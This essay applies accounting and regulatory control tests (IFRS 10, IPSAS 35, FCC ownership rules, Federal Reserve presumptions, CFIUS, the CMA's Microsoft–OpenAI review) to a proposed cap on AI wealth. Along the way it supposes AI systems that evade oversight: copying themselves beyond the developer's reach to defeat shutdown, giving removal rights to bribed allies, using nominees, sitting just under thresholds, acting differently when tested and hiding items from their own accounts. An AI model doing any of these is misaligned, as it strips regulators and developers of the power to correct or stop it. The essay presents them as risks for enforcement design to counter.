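The US rules on dismissal are stricter than those in IFRS 10. The accounting firm PwC says that a right to dismiss the manager, which US accountants call a kick-out right, affects who has power only if one party can exercise it alone. In its example, a general partner owns 12 percent of a property partnership and makes the main decisions. The other investors can replace the general partner by majority vote at any time, for any reason, but the general partner still has power. A board's right to dismiss the manager normally does not count either, because PwC treats the board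 as representing all the shareholders.

Under IFRS 10, an independent board's right to replace the manager, which held a 20 percent investment, was enough to make the manager an agent. For a cap on AI wealth, the IFRS approach seems better where the board is small, well informed and able to hire someone else. The US approach is safer where dismissal depends on thousands of investors organizing against an AI that already runs the business.

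### An AI that its developer can switch off

Today, a developer that owns an AI can switch it off, retrain it or replace it without giving a reason. Read literally, the shortcut in IFRS 10 would make such an AI an agent in everything it does, even if the developer had not invested in the businesses the AI ran. The AI would therefore control nothing, and accountants would ask whether the developer controlled those businesses.

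This makes sense if the AI works for the developer and the developer takes the profits, because the wealth is then the developer's. But if the developer receives nothing from a business, the developer has no variable returns from it and so does not control it either. The AI could then run the business for years without the value of the business counting toward anybody's total.

But the shortcut applies only if the removal right is substantive, and a developer may find its right hard to use against one AI in one business. Suppose a single model serves 100 million customers and manages 3,000 companies. If the developer can remove it from one company only by switching it off everywhere, the cost would probably deter the developer. The developer may also not know that the AI manages the company, or may have no substitute that could keep the company running. If someone has copied the model to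 machines outside the developer's reach, switching off the original would not remove the manager.

Replacing the AI with a newer version might make little difference, because the new version could take over the same contracts and pursue the same aims. Retraining the AI could give the developer more influence than dismissing it would, since retraining could change its aims. An assessor should therefore ask what the developer could change about the AI's decisions, as well as whether the developer could stop them.

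The answer would change if AI systems gained legal rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* distinguishes suspending an AI, which preserves its weights and current state, from deleting it. For AI systems that the law recognizes as natural persons, it proposes that preventive suspension require specific signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, someone would represent the suspended AI, and the government might have to justify extending the suspension.

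The right to suspend an AI in this way is closer to a right to dismiss for breach of contract than to a right to dismiss without cause, so it would be a protective right under IFRS 10 and would not make the AI an agent. The better the law protected an AI from shutdown, the more of the businesses it ran would count toward its cap. This is reasonable, because an AI that nobody can easily stop is more independent of the people it is supposed to serve.

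*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* treats AI companies differently because a state may dissolve any company it has created. If the power to dissolve a company counted as a removal right, every AI company would be the state's agent and a cap would never apply to one. *IPSAS 35* (2024), a standard for public bodies from the International Federation of Accountants, avoids a similar problem by not treating regulatory control alone as power over a body. Under a cap, the state's powers to suspend or dissolve AI systems should likewise not be enough to make those systems its agents.

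A right to dismiss an AI also helps only if somebody uses it in time. Suppose an AI manages $50 billion and can transfer up to $20 million a day without approval. If its supervisors took three days to notice a problem and lock it out, it could move $60 million first. Treating the AI purely as an agent would count its control as zero, even though it could do a lot with $60 million. A drafter could count the amount an AI can commit before anyone can stop it.

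### A removal right in friendly hands

An AI could use the shortcut to hide its control by giving the right to remove it to someone who would never exercise that right. Suppose an AI runs an investment company worth $1 billion, and the company's founding document lets a shareholder named Marta dismiss the AI at any time. She owns 0.1 percent of the shares, worth $1 million. The company also pays her $300,000 a year to supervise the AI, which ends if she dismisses it. Even if the AI lost a fifth of the company's value, Marta would lose only $200,000 on her shares, less than a year's pay.

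An accountant could question whether Marta's right is substantive, because she would lose so much by using it. If she were acting for the AI, the accountant would also add her rights to the AI's own, which would leave nobody independent able to dismiss the AI. The accountant would have to know about her reward to make either argument, and there might be no record of it in the company's papers if the AI had privately promised to fund her research after she retired.

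A cap could therefore require anyone who relies on a removal right to prove that the person who holds it is independent. The assessor would want to know how the holder gets information about the business, since a supervisor who sees only the AI's reports will find it hard to judge its work. For large businesses, the assessor could require a drill in which the holder suspends the AI for a week and another manager takes over. If the company cannot pay its staff that week, the holder cannot easily remove the AI. Passing the drill would prove that the holder was able to remove the AI, but the assessor would still have to judge whether she would be willing to.

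### Running a business for a purpose

The AI that ran a newspaper for no pay would not control it under IFRS 10, because the AI had no variable returns. A paid AI with no other stake in a business could also avoid being counted as controlling it by giving up its fee. The AASB text gives the example of a party that loses control because its contract for performance-related fees ends.

IPSAS 35 would handle this better. It follows IFRS 10 closely but refers to "benefits" instead of returns, and benefits can be non-financial. A government body benefits when another body's work furthers its objectives. Suppose a health ministry directs an agency that vaccinates children. The ministry receives no dividend, but if the agency failed, the ministry might have to do the work itself or provide more money. The ministry's benefits therefore vary with the agency's performance.

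By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted to eliminate malaria would benefit from directing a company that made mosquito nets, even if it received no fee. The AI might be equally pleased if another company made nets on its own initiative, but it would not control that company. Under IPSAS 35, a controller must be able to direct the other body to further the controller's objectives, so shared objectives alone are not enough.

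IFAC also covers bodies whose activities were fixed in advance. A founder may already have exercised the right to direct such a body when setting it up. This would give an assessor a better argument than IFRS 10 does against an AI that set up a company to run on autopilot.

Non-financial benefits cause a new difficulty, however. Suppose a developer trains an AI to pursue whatever is best for a fund's pensioners, and the AI makes all the fund's investment decisions. Whenever the fund does well, the AI's objective advances, so the AI receives a non-financial benefit. If the assessor considered only this benefit and the AI's power over investments, a perfectly loyal manager would count as the fund's controller.

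Under the public-sector standard, a government department that acts solely on a minister's behalf is the minister's agent. But if the minister has delegated a power to the department and cannot direct how it uses that power, the department is acting in its own right. An assessor could similarly ask whether the pension fund's trustees can change the AI's aims. If they tell it to sell its oil shares and it does so, it is probably working for them. If it keeps the shares because it believes it knows better, it is relying on its own judgment, even if it wants to help the pensioners.

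### Evidence of an AI's objectives

A government body's objectives are usually in a statute. An AI's developer may publish the instructions it trained the AI to follow, but these show only what the developer intended. Choices that cost money are better evidence of the AI's objectives. Suppose an AI manages five companies and has each of them sell computing time to the same research group for $2 million less than the market price. One such sale might be a mistake, but five suggest that the AI was willing to spend $10 million of other people's money to help the group. Before drawing that conclusion, the assessor would have to check that no client had asked for the discounts.

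The assessor could also test copies of the AI on invented decisions in which profit conflicted with the suspected objective. If a copy gave up $1 million to help the research group but refused to give up $10 million, the assessor would learn roughly how much the objective mattered to it. But an AI that recognized the test might behave differently, and its written explanations might leave out its real reasons. Records of real decisions made before the investigation began would usually be more reliable.

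These inquiries would be slow and easy to dispute. A cap on command that had no returns condition would avoid many of them, because the assessor would only have to ask who could overrule the AI. If nobody independent could, the business would count toward the cap regardless of the AI's objectives. Objectives would matter mainly in borderline cases, such as deciding whether an AI that ignored its clients' wishes was still acting for them.

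### People who might act for an AI

As long as AI systems cannot hold shares or sign contracts, they need people or companies to do so for them. Even an AI with full property rights might use human nominees to stay below a cap. Under IFRS 10, such a nominee is a de facto agent if the possible controller can direct it to act on the controller's behalf, with or without a contract. The accountant then adds the agent's decision-making rights and indirect returns to the possible controller's own.

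IFRS 10 lists relationships that may indicate a de facto agent. BDO gives a similar US list and notes that a de facto agent can be a person as well as a company.

| Relationship with the possible controller | Human who could fit it |
|---|---|
| A related party | The owner of a small firm whose policies an AI can strongly influence |
| Received a stake as a gift or loan from the controller | Omar, if the AI had lent him the $400,000 for his shares in the shipping company |
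| Needs the controller's approval to sell, transfer or pledge a stake | Ruth, if she could not sell or pledge her Northgate shares without the AI's consent |
| Cannot finance its operations without money from the controller that bears some of the risk | A shopkeeper whose business survives on an AI's loans |
| Has most of the same directors or senior managers (IFRS list only) | No individual, since this describes companies |
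| Is an officer, employee or director of the controller (US list only) | An employee of an AI-run company, if the cap treated the company and the AI as one |
| Has a close business relationship | A lawyer whose largest client is the AI |

Under IFRS 10, a relationship in the table is a reason to investigate, and the accountant still has to judge whether the person acts for the controller. A large law firm, for example, might be independent enough to refuse an AI client. In the US, most of these relationships automatically make someone a de facto agent. The US approach would be easier for an assessor to apply, but it would wrongly count more independent people as agents.

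PwC explains that the rule about approval for sales exists because a company could otherwise "park" its stake with someone else and control that person by restricting what they did with it. Someone who can sell the stake freely is not a de facto agent under this rule. Neither is someone who can pledge it as security for a loan, but only if the loan would bring in most of the stake's value. PwC suggests 80 percent as a rough guide. If two independent parties each need the other's approval to sell, neither is the other's de facto agent.

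The rule on gifts would apply to an AI that passed shares to a friend to stay below its limit, but also to one that gave shares to a hospital and had no further influence over them. A cap should probably exempt a gift once the recipient has shown that it votes and sells the shares as it pleases. Otherwise, an AI near its limit would have little reason to give anything away.

Another US rule would work badly for human nominees. When accountants assess a manager's fee, they count a related party's stake in a business in proportion to the manager's share of that party. In Deloitte's example, a manager owns 20 percent of a related party that owns 40 percent of a business, so the manager counts as having 8 percent. Nobody can own a share of a person, so a 40 percent stake held by an AI's human friend would probably count as zero. A cap should count the whole stake if the friend holds it for the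 AI.

Companies that have the same developer would not necessarily be related either. In one of BDO's examples, two companies are not related parties even though the same investor has significant influence, but not control, over both. In the US, shareholders who regularly vote the same way do not put companies under common control unless they have agreed to vote that way. Like the SEC's rule on groups, these rules would not cover two AI-run companies whose decisions came from the same model.

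### When advice becomes direction

The accounting lists of relationships would leave out many people who do what an AI wants. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) describes users who wear engagement rings to mark their relationships with AI companions and grieve when an update changes a companion's behavior. A shareholder this attached to an AI might vote however it asked, without a contract or payment. The US definition of related parties covers the close relatives of a company's managers and principal owners but does not mention AI companions.

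Cheong also points out that the company behind a companion can alter or end it. If that company had trained the companion to recommend certain votes, the shareholder would be acting for the company. The assessor would need to find out who chose the advice before counting the votes toward an AI's total.

The general test in IFRS 10 could still cover the shareholder, because an ability to direct someone does not have to come from a contract. But people often follow good advice without giving up control. A patient who takes every medicine a doctor prescribes can still refuse the next one. The standard does not specify how reliably one party must persuade another before accountants should treat that influence as an ability to direct.

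A long record of agreement can be misleading. A human director might accept 100 of an AI's proposals in a row. If an independent director had a 99 percent chance of agreeing with each proposal, the chance of accepting all 100 would be 37 percent. At 95 percent, it would be 0.6 percent. (Both results assume that the decisions are statistically independent.) An assessor could estimate how often an independent director would agree by showing a sample of the proposals to experienced directors who did not know what the AI had recommended.

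Disagreements reveal more, so the assessor could look for proposals the director first opposed and check whether the AI changed its plan or the director gave in. The time spent on each decision also matters. A director who approves 300 contracts in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, which is too short to read one.

A director who accepts every proposal the AI makes may still be using it as a tool. If she set the company's goals and the AI is good at achieving them, its proposals will usually suit her. There would be stronger evidence that the AI controls the company if it had steered the company toward an aim she did not share, or had withheld information that might have changed her mind.

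### Who would prepare an AI's accounts

Both standards are written for an organization that is deciding whether it controls another and must therefore consolidate it. BDO calls this organization the "reporting entity". Its staff have its contracts and know about its informal arrangements, and if it publishes audited accounts, an outside auditor checks their conclusions. An AI generally has no accounts, directors or auditor. The same is true of a rich individual who controls several companies. Each company may prepare accounts without anyone adding up everything the individual controls.

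An AI could prepare its own statement of what it owned and controlled. It would have the most information about its dealings and could update the statement every day, but it would also have the most to gain from leaving something out. Its developer might have the logs needed to check the statement. However, a developer that took a share of the AI's income would want that income to continue, and one that had released the model for others to run might know nothing about the AI's business.

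*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* proposes that AI persons name a representative, either a human or another AI, to speak for them while they are suspended, and that the government keep a database of these representatives. A cap could require the representative to sign the AI's accounts, so that someone is responsible for errors. But the representative should not also be the auditor. An AI would naturally choose someone it trusted, so its representative is one of the first people an assessor should investigate as a possible de facto agent.

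An independent auditor with access to the AI's messages and records of its decisions could check the accounts. The enforcing authority should choose and pay this auditor, since an AI that chose its own might look for a lenient one. Banks, companies and lenders could separately report their contracts with the AI. If Northgate reported a 20-year management contract that was missing from the AI's statement, the assessor would know to investigate it. To hide the contract, the AI would have to persuade Northgate to leave it out too.

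Someone would also have to decide which AI the accounts covered. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* points out that one language model can have billions of brief, overlapping instances running on different servers. If each instance filed its own accounts, most would end before the filing date and have nothing to report. A robot with its own memory and no backup would be much easier to identify.

For language models, the accounts could cover all instances that draw on the same money or follow the same private instructions. There is a partial precedent in public accounting, where IFAC notes that a country's executive, legislature and courts may prepare one set of accounts together, although the constitution separates their powers. An AI's instances could likewise share accounts without anyone having to prove that they formed a single person. The accounts would have to include every instance that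 could spend the money, and would have to name someone who could answer questions about it.

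## Control tests written to enforce ownership limits

Accountants decide who controls a company so that investors can understand its finances. Regulators of broadcasting, banking, mergers and foreign investment also decide this, because the law restricts who may control certain businesses. A finding of control can block a deal, force a sale or bring an investor under federal supervision, so companies have a strong reason to structure their affairs to avoid it. An AI close to its wealth cap would have the same reason to avoid being found in control of a company.

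### Limits on owning television stations

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses US broadcasters and limits how many stations one company may own. According to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026), its first television rule, in 1941, limited each owner to three stations. In 1985 the FCC capped the reach of one owner's stations at 25 percent of the country's television households. Congress told the FCC to raise the cap to 35 percent in 1996 and 39 percent in 2004. Separate rules limit how many stations a company may own in one local market.

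A station "reaches" every television household in its market, whether or not anyone watches. But the FCC counts only half of the households for stations on UHF channels, which older televisions received poorly. An owner of only UHF stations could therefore reach 78 percent of households and still comply. The FCC kept the discount after the switch to digital broadcasting, which removed most of the reason for it. A wealth cap that valued one kind of asset at half price would have the same weakness, because AI systems near the limit would buy that kind.

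The FCC also counts some stations that a company does not own. These are its main rules:

| Link to a station | When the FCC counts the station |
|---|---|
| Voting shares | At 5 percent, or 20 percent for certain passive investors such as banks and insurers |
| Options and convertible debt | Normally only after the holder exercises or converts them |
| Supplying its programs | Above 15 percent of weekly hours, if the supplier already owns a station in that market |
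| Selling its advertising (a joint sales agreement) | Above 15 percent of weekly advertising time, if the seller already owns a station in that market; radio only |
| Debt and shares combined | Above 33 percent of the station's assets, if the investor also supplies more than 15 percent of its programs or has a countable interest in another local station |

The FCC began counting television joint sales agreements toward its ownership limits in 2014 and decided to stop in 2017. The Supreme Court let that decision stand in 2021.

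The rule on debt would be useful in a cap because it covers combinations of two ties that might be harmless separately. Suppose an AI lends $21 million to a station with $60 million of assets, or 35 percent. The FCC would not count the station toward the AI's limit if the AI were only a lender, but it would if the AI also supplied a fifth of the programs. A cap could similarly count a company that got more than a third of its money and some essential service from the same AI. The FCC's treatment of options is a poor model, since it lets a company arrange to buy a station long before the station counts.

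### Six questions about who runs a station

A company may also have control of a station without crossing any of these lines. In *Intermountain Microwave*, a 1963 decision about a communications licence, the FCC asked six questions:

- Does the licence holder have unrestricted use of the facilities and equipment?
- Who controls daily operations?
- Who makes and carries out policy decisions, including preparing applications to the FCC?
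- Who hires, supervises and dismisses the staff?
- Who pays the bills, including operating expenses?
- Who receives the money and profits?

In broadcasting cases, the FCC usually groups these matters under programming, personnel and finances. It weighs the answers together, and no set number of them decides the case.

An assessor could answer most of the six questions from payroll, bank records and server logs. The questions also work where an AI takes no profit, because only the last is about who gets the money. If an AI ran a newspaper unpaid, it would still be the answer to several of the others.

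### Nexstar, Mission and WPIX

Nexstar is the largest owner of local television stations in the United States. When it bought Tribune in 2019, it had to sell the New York station WPIX to stay under the national cap. Scripps bought WPIX, then sold it to Mission Broadcasting in December 2020. Mission is what the industry calls a sidecar, a separate company whose stations a larger broadcaster helps to run.

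Lerman Senter's *FCC Issues $1.8 Million Penalty Against Nexstar and Mission; Orders Station Divestiture* explains that Nexstar obtained an option to buy WPIX from Mission and supplied all of the station's programs. Supplying the programs did not make WPIX count toward Nexstar's total under the ownership cap, because Nexstar owned no other station in New York. Mission disclosed both arrangements when it applied to buy WPIX, and the FCC approved the purchase. Nexstar was providing everything WPIX broadcast less than two years after selling the station to comply with the cap.

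In March 2024 the FCC issued a notice of apparent liability, which is an accusation with a proposed penalty. It found that the companies' arrangements, both on paper and in practice, gave Nexstar de facto control of WPIX without permission. Nexstar had also guaranteed Mission's main debts, and this gave it a countable interest in the station and took it over the 39 percent cap. Lerman Senter put the proposed penalties at $1,837,185:

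| Violation | Nexstar | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transfer of control | $612,395 | $612,395 |
| Exceeding the national cap | $612,395 | None |

The notice also called for a sale within 12 months.

Nexstar replied that the FCC was unlawfully trying to overturn its own 2020 approval and had changed the rules without warning, according to Communications Daily's *Nexstar* (2024). Nexstar also said that it had relied on the approval in good faith for more than three years and that an agency may not abandon a policy without explaining why, The Desk reported. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, agreed that Nexstar might have too much control over WPIX but worried that companies would no longer be able to rely on FCC decisions, according to The Desk.

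Nexstar's argument is strongest for the option and the programming agreement, because the FCC had seen both. It is weaker for how the companies ran the station afterward. A wealth cap could avoid some of this dispute if each approval covered only the terms and conduct that the AI had disclosed, and lapsed when either changed.

The FCC said its findings applied only to these companies and this station, but other broadcasters were nervous. One lawyer quoted in Communications Daily's *Nexstar, Mission $1.8 Million NAL Creates Uncertainty for Other Broadcasters* (2024) thought anyone with a sidecar would be "saying 'uh oh'". The FCC (2024) then attached conditions to Mission's purchase of a second station, WADL, which Nexstar was also going to operate. A commissioner objected, in a statement on the FCC website, that a notice of apparent liability is not a final decision. He said FCC staff were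 either prejudging the WPIX case or making new policy without authority.

### The end of the national cap

In August 2025 Nexstar agreed to buy another large rival, Tegna, for $6.2 billion. Together they would reach 54.5 percent of households, even after the UHF discount. The FCC waived the cap and approved the deal on March 19, 2026. Opponents had cited WPIX as a sign that Nexstar might be evading the ownership rules through its sidecars. The FCC said the waiver made this argument moot, and noted that the WPIX case was still open.

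In April a federal judge ordered Nexstar to run Tegna's stations separately until an antitrust trial, and Nexstar said it would appeal (WYSU, *Judge halts local TV giant Nexstar's takeover of rival Tegna until trial*, 2026). In July a different court dismissed challenges to the FCC's approval of the deal (Jacobson, *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal*, 2026). The merger was still legally unresolved a month later (Cobb and Manfredi, *FCC Votes to Repeal National Broadcast Ownership Cap*, 2026).

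On August 6 the FCC voted 2–1 to abolish the national cap, according to Law360's *FCC Lifts 39% Broadcast Ownership Cap In Controversial Vote*. The repeal takes effect on January 11, 2027, so the 39 percent limit is still in force in December 2026. After that, the FCC will review each large deal to decide whether it serves the public interest (FCC, 2026).

Whether the FCC had the power to do this depends on a few words in the law. In 2024 its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, said the FCC had to enforce the 39 percent limit until Congress changed it. The 2026 majority pointed out that Congress had told the FCC to "modify its rules" and had not written a limit into the statute. On this reading, the FCC could modify the rules again. A wealth cap is more likely to last if the statute states the number and specifies who, if anyone, may waive it.

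The WPIX case also shows how slow enforcement can make evasion profitable. The FCC took more than three years to accuse Nexstar and had not reached a final decision two years later. Suppose an AI makes $4 million a year from a similar arrangement. After three and a quarter years it would have made $13 million, more than ten times the $1.2 million the FCC proposed to fine Nexstar. An order to sell would end the profits but let the AI keep what it had earned. If assessors caught only one such arrangement in four, the penalty would have to exceed $52 million to make evasion unprofitable on average.

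### The Federal Reserve's tiers

US law restricts the other businesses of companies that control banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises those companies. A company controls a bank if it has 25 percent of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. It also controls a bank if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management or policies. Covington's *The Federal Reserve's Final Control Rule* (2020) notes that the first two tests are clear but that the third had created substantial uncertainty.

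The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* addressed this by adding presumptions to its regulations, with effect from September 30, 2020. A presumption is a conclusion that the authority will accept unless somebody proves otherwise. The more votes an investor has, the fewer other links it takes to trigger one:

| Link to the company | Under 5 percent of votes | 5 to 10 percent | 10 to 15 percent | 15 to 25 percent |
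|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the board | Half | A quarter | A quarter | A quarter |
| Business with the investor, as a share of the company's revenue or expenses | No limit | 10 percent | 5 percent | 2 percent |
| Investor's people among its senior managers | No limit | Two, or the chief executive | Two, or the chief executive | One |
| Contract rights that greatly restrict its decisions | No limit | Any | Any | Any |
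| Seeking other shareholders' votes to replace directors | No limit | No limit | A quarter of the board | A quarter of the board |

Each entry is the level at which the Federal Reserve presumes control. An investor with 8 percent of a company's votes could buy 6 percent of its output without triggering the presumption, but an investor with 12 percent could not. The Federal Reserve reasoned that business ties and votes together make a controlling influence more likely, according to regreport.info's *Final rule codifies presumptions used by Fed to determine bank control* (2020). At every level, holding a third of the company's total equity also triggers the presumption, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Adopts Final Rule for Determining Control*.

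This would be much broader than Delaware's 2025 definition of a controlling stockholder, which counts power over the business only if the stockholder also has at least a third of the votes.

The presumption about management agreements applies when a contract lets one company direct, or significantly influence, another's general management, overall operations or most important policies, even if the first company holds no votes in the second. This would suit a cap on what an AI controls, since an AI could not avoid the cap by owning no shares. However, an adviser to an investment fund is presumed to control it only if the adviser also has 5 percent of the votes or 25 percent of the equity, so an AI that chose all of a fund's investments for a flat fee would not trigger the presumption. Anyone drafting such a cap would have to decide whether to keep this exception for advisers.

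The Federal Reserve also presumes that a company controls a business if it consolidates that business under US accounting rules, but it can still find control where accountants have found none. An assessor could treat published accounts the same way.

The Federal Reserve generally counts options and convertible debt as if the holder had already exercised or converted them. If an AI has 4 percent of the votes and an option on another 12 percent, it counts as having 16 percent. That puts it in the top tier, where doing 2 percent of the company's business is enough for a presumption of control. A loan convertible into 30 percent of the votes gives the lender control immediately. The assessor does not need to ask whether exercising the option would be profitable or whether the AI has the money, which avoids many of the arguments that arise under IFRS 10. The drawback is that even an option to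 buy shares at three times their value counts in full. The Federal Reserve makes an exception for certain non-voting shares that gain votes only after the investor has sold them to widely scattered buyers, since the investor never gets to vote them.

Regulators had worried about investors with 10 percent of the votes who threatened to sell their shares unless a company met their demands. The 2020 rule did not make such threats grounds for presuming control, according to regreport.info. A cap on AI wealth might do so, because a company could find the threat very hard to ignore if it came from an AI that also held much of the company's debt.

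### Are presumptions fair, and do they work?

Presumptions of control will catch some innocent deals. An AI might own 12 percent of a small company and buy 6 percent of its output only because the company makes good parts. The usual reply is that the investor can rebut the presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* notes. An AI could produce records of votes it lost or advice the managers rejected.

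Goodwin (2020) reports that formal hearings on control are rare, and that investors often treat the presumptions of control as fixed limits and design their deals to stay below them. An innocent investor will often find it cheaper to reduce its stake than to argue, so rebuttal is a weak protection unless it is quick and cheap. Federal Reserve staff give informal guidance before a deal, and an assessor could do the same.

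The alternative also has drawbacks. Before 2020, investors often had to negotiate individual promises to remain passive, and Morrison Foerster expected the rule to make this largely unnecessary. With a published table, everyone at least knows in advance what will cause trouble.

The tiers also show investors how to avoid a presumption of control. An AI could hold 14.9 percent of a company's votes and account for 4.9 percent of its business, and have real influence without triggering either presumption. The Federal Reserve can still find control below these thresholds, but it would have to prove it. The tiers are harder to design around than Enron's 3 percent rule, which one small payment from an outsider could satisfy. An investor who wants more votes has to give up business, managers or board seats.

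An assessor could also check whether AI systems were structuring deals to stay just below the thresholds. If stakes between 10 and 15 percent were spread evenly, only about one in 50 would fall between 14.9 and 15 percent. If one in five did, the assessor would have good reason to examine those stakes, and perhaps to move the threshold.

The best argument for presumptions in a wealth cap is that the AI has most of the evidence. It knows what it said to a company's managers and why it bought an option, while the assessor may have only a contract. If the assessor has to prove everything, the AI gains by keeping poor records, as it would under the default in IFRS 10. A presumption gives the AI a reason to keep good records, because it needs them to rebut the presumption.

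### The US test for foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Its rules define control, in 31 CFR 800.208, as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not anyone uses that power. The definition has no tiers, and the power may be direct or indirect. It may come from a majority of votes, a dominant minority, board seats, proxies, a special share, a contract, an informal arrangement to act together or any other means.

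The regulation lists examples of important matters. They include:

- selling, leasing or pledging the main assets
- mergers, reorganizations and closing the business
- closing, moving or substantially changing factories and research sites
- major spending, new shares or debt, dividends and the operating budget
- new lines of business and significant contracts
- policies on confidential information
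- appointing or dismissing senior managers, and staff with access to sensitive technology

Oregon's list of forbidden powers over medical practices works similarly, but most of these decisions arise in any business. The words "or any other similarly important matters" also prevent a company from avoiding the test through a decision the drafter forgot to list. An AI-specific version might add control over computing capacity and AI model weights.

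CFIUS also lists several vetoes that do not amount to control by themselves. An investor may block the sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets, a voluntary bankruptcy filing, or contracts between the company and its majority owner. It may also prevent its stake from being diluted when the company issues new shares. A veto over the operating budget is not on the list, so CFIUS can decide case by case whether it gives control. This approach is a better starting point for a wealth cap than a rule that vetoes never count.

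For options and convertible debt, CFIUS considers how soon conversion might happen, whether it depends on something the investor controls, and whether the resulting stake and rights are already clear. An AI that could convert a loan tomorrow would probably count as holding the stake, while one that could convert only if the company went public in ten years might not count yet. This approach would miss fewer real controllers than the FCC's and catch fewer harmless options than the Federal Reserve's, but it would require more judgement than either.

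### Why Microsoft did not control OpenAI

Britain's CMA, which found that Microsoft had in effect acquired part of Inflection, also investigated Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. UK merger law recognizes three levels of control. A controlling interest is outright legal control, usually through votes. De facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy, meaning its strategy and market behavior. Material influence is the ability to affect that policy without determining it.

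Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA was too late to review that acquisition of influence, so it investigated whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) examined three sources of power and concluded that Microsoft had not.

The first was money. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, more than anyone else, but its formal rights mostly protected that investment. It had no seat on the board of OpenAI or of the non-profit that managed it. Microsoft had once had the right to appoint a director, but that right ended in 2023 without being used. OpenAI had also become less dependent on Microsoft by raising $6.6 billion in October 2024 from a group that included other large investors, and by arranging $4.4 billion in bank credit.

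Microsoft's second means of putting significant pressure on OpenAI was computing, because it had been the company's only supplier for years. In January 2025 the two relaxed this arrangement. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on most new capacity, but OpenAI could buy the rest elsewhere and build more of its own. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for the service that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models.

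The third was Microsoft's exclusive licence to much of OpenAI's technology, which OpenAI could also use itself. In 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI made a deal with Apple, and the CMA found other cases in which OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests.

The CMA had opened the investigation because of the events of November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman and all of OpenAI's staff, and he returned as chief executive within days. The CMA thought he might not have returned without Microsoft's help. But most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign, and Microsoft's views on the new board were not decisive.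 The CMA judged that Microsoft had influenced the events without driving them.

The distinction between influencing and determining policy is reasonable, but a wealth cap that counted only de facto control would have a large gap. An AI could supply most of a company's money and computing power, hold an exclusive licence to its technology and help reinstate its chief executive without being counted as controlling the company. A cap could at least require an AI to disclose every company over which it had material influence.

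The CMA's investigation took 15 months, as Macfarlanes note, and the companies changed their computing agreement about six weeks before it ended. The CMA relied particularly on that change and ruled only on the partnership "in its current form". OpenAI's growing need for computing power adequately explains the new terms, but an AI under investigation could reduce its control over a company until the assessor had decided, and then restore it. An assessor should therefore judge control on the day an investigation opens as well as on the day it ends.

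OpenAI also changed its account, first telling the CMA that Microsoft could not even materially influence it, but months later describing five critical inputs that gave Microsoft potential leverage, with examples of their use. A company may have reasons to play down an AI's influence while the two are on good terms, or exaggerate it when they are negotiating, so the assessor would need internal messages from both the company and the AI.

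### How the tests compare

| Test | Who has to prove control? | Do unexercised rights count? |
|---|---|---|
| FCC | The FCC, when it alleges a violation | Options normally do not |
| Federal Reserve | The investor must rebut a presumption; otherwise the Federal Reserve | Options generally count in full |
| CFIUS | Nobody has a formal burden; CFIUS decides | Powers do; options depend on timing and who controls the trigger |
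| CMA | The CMA, which at first needs only to believe that there "is or may be" a merger | An ability to influence or determine policy is enough |

None of the four tests requires the controller to gain or lose money. One of the FCC's six questions concerns profits, and a large share of the equity can trigger a Federal Reserve presumption of control, but a party can have control without either. The regulators are trying to limit power, so they do not need to know whether the controller profits from it. This supports applying a cap on what an AI commands even when the AI lacks the financial stake that IFRS 10 and ASC 810 require.

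The burden of proof can also depend on when the question comes up. A company that asks the FCC to approve a purchase has to prove that the benefits it claims are more likely than not to occur. If the FCC later accuses the company of taking control secretly, the FCC must prove it, and the Justice Department has to sue to collect an unpaid penalty. A wealth cap could use this difference by requiring an AI to seek approval before signing a large option, loan or management contract. The AI would then have to show that the contract did not take it over the limit, and refusing at that point would not disrupt an existing business.

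The evidence about evasion consists of individual cases and lawyers' observations, so it cannot show which test is evaded most often. WPIX suggests that separate ownership on paper can hide a great deal of control when a regulator approves the contracts but does not check how the parties carry them out. Bank investors openly plan deals around the published thresholds, which is lawful and may be what the Federal Reserve wants if staying below them keeps investors passive. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can learn little about how well its broader definition resists such planning. An authority enforcing a wealth cap could gather better evidence by rechecking every year a sample of AI systems just below each threshold to see how many had control after all.

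## One case decided under each test, and how much to count

Suppose the law lets AI systems own property but limits each to $10 million. An AI has $3 million in cash and a $5 million note from Alder Foods, an invented company that makes frozen meals. Alder has assets of $200 million and debts of $150 million, including the note, which leaves equity of $50 million. It has 10 million shares, so each has a book value of $5. The AI may convert its note at that price into 1 million new shares at any time.

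| Who directs the votes | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | 4.0 million (40 percent) | 4.0 million (36.4 percent) |
| The AI, under a voting agreement with other shareholders | 4.6 million (46 percent) | 4.6 million (41.8 percent) |
| The AI, through its own shares | None | 1.0 million (9.1 percent) |
| Many small shareholders | 1.4 million (14 percent) | 1.4 million (12.7 percent) |
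| Total | 10.0 million | 11.0 million |

After converting, the AI would direct 5.6 million of 11 million votes, or 50.9 percent. With a $4 million note, it would have directed exactly half, 5.4 million of 10.8 million, so its majority depends on the last $1 million of the loan.

The AI also manages Alder for a fee that an unrelated manager would accept. Alder's board can dismiss it. The voting agreement lasts ten years, and the AI may vote however it likes, with no duty to the shareholders who signed.

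### Who controls Alder

Under IFRS 10, the AI probably controls the company. Its conversion right looks substantive, because the AI can use it today, needs no cash to do so and would gain a majority. It also has variable returns from its fee, interest and any rise in the value of the shares it could obtain.

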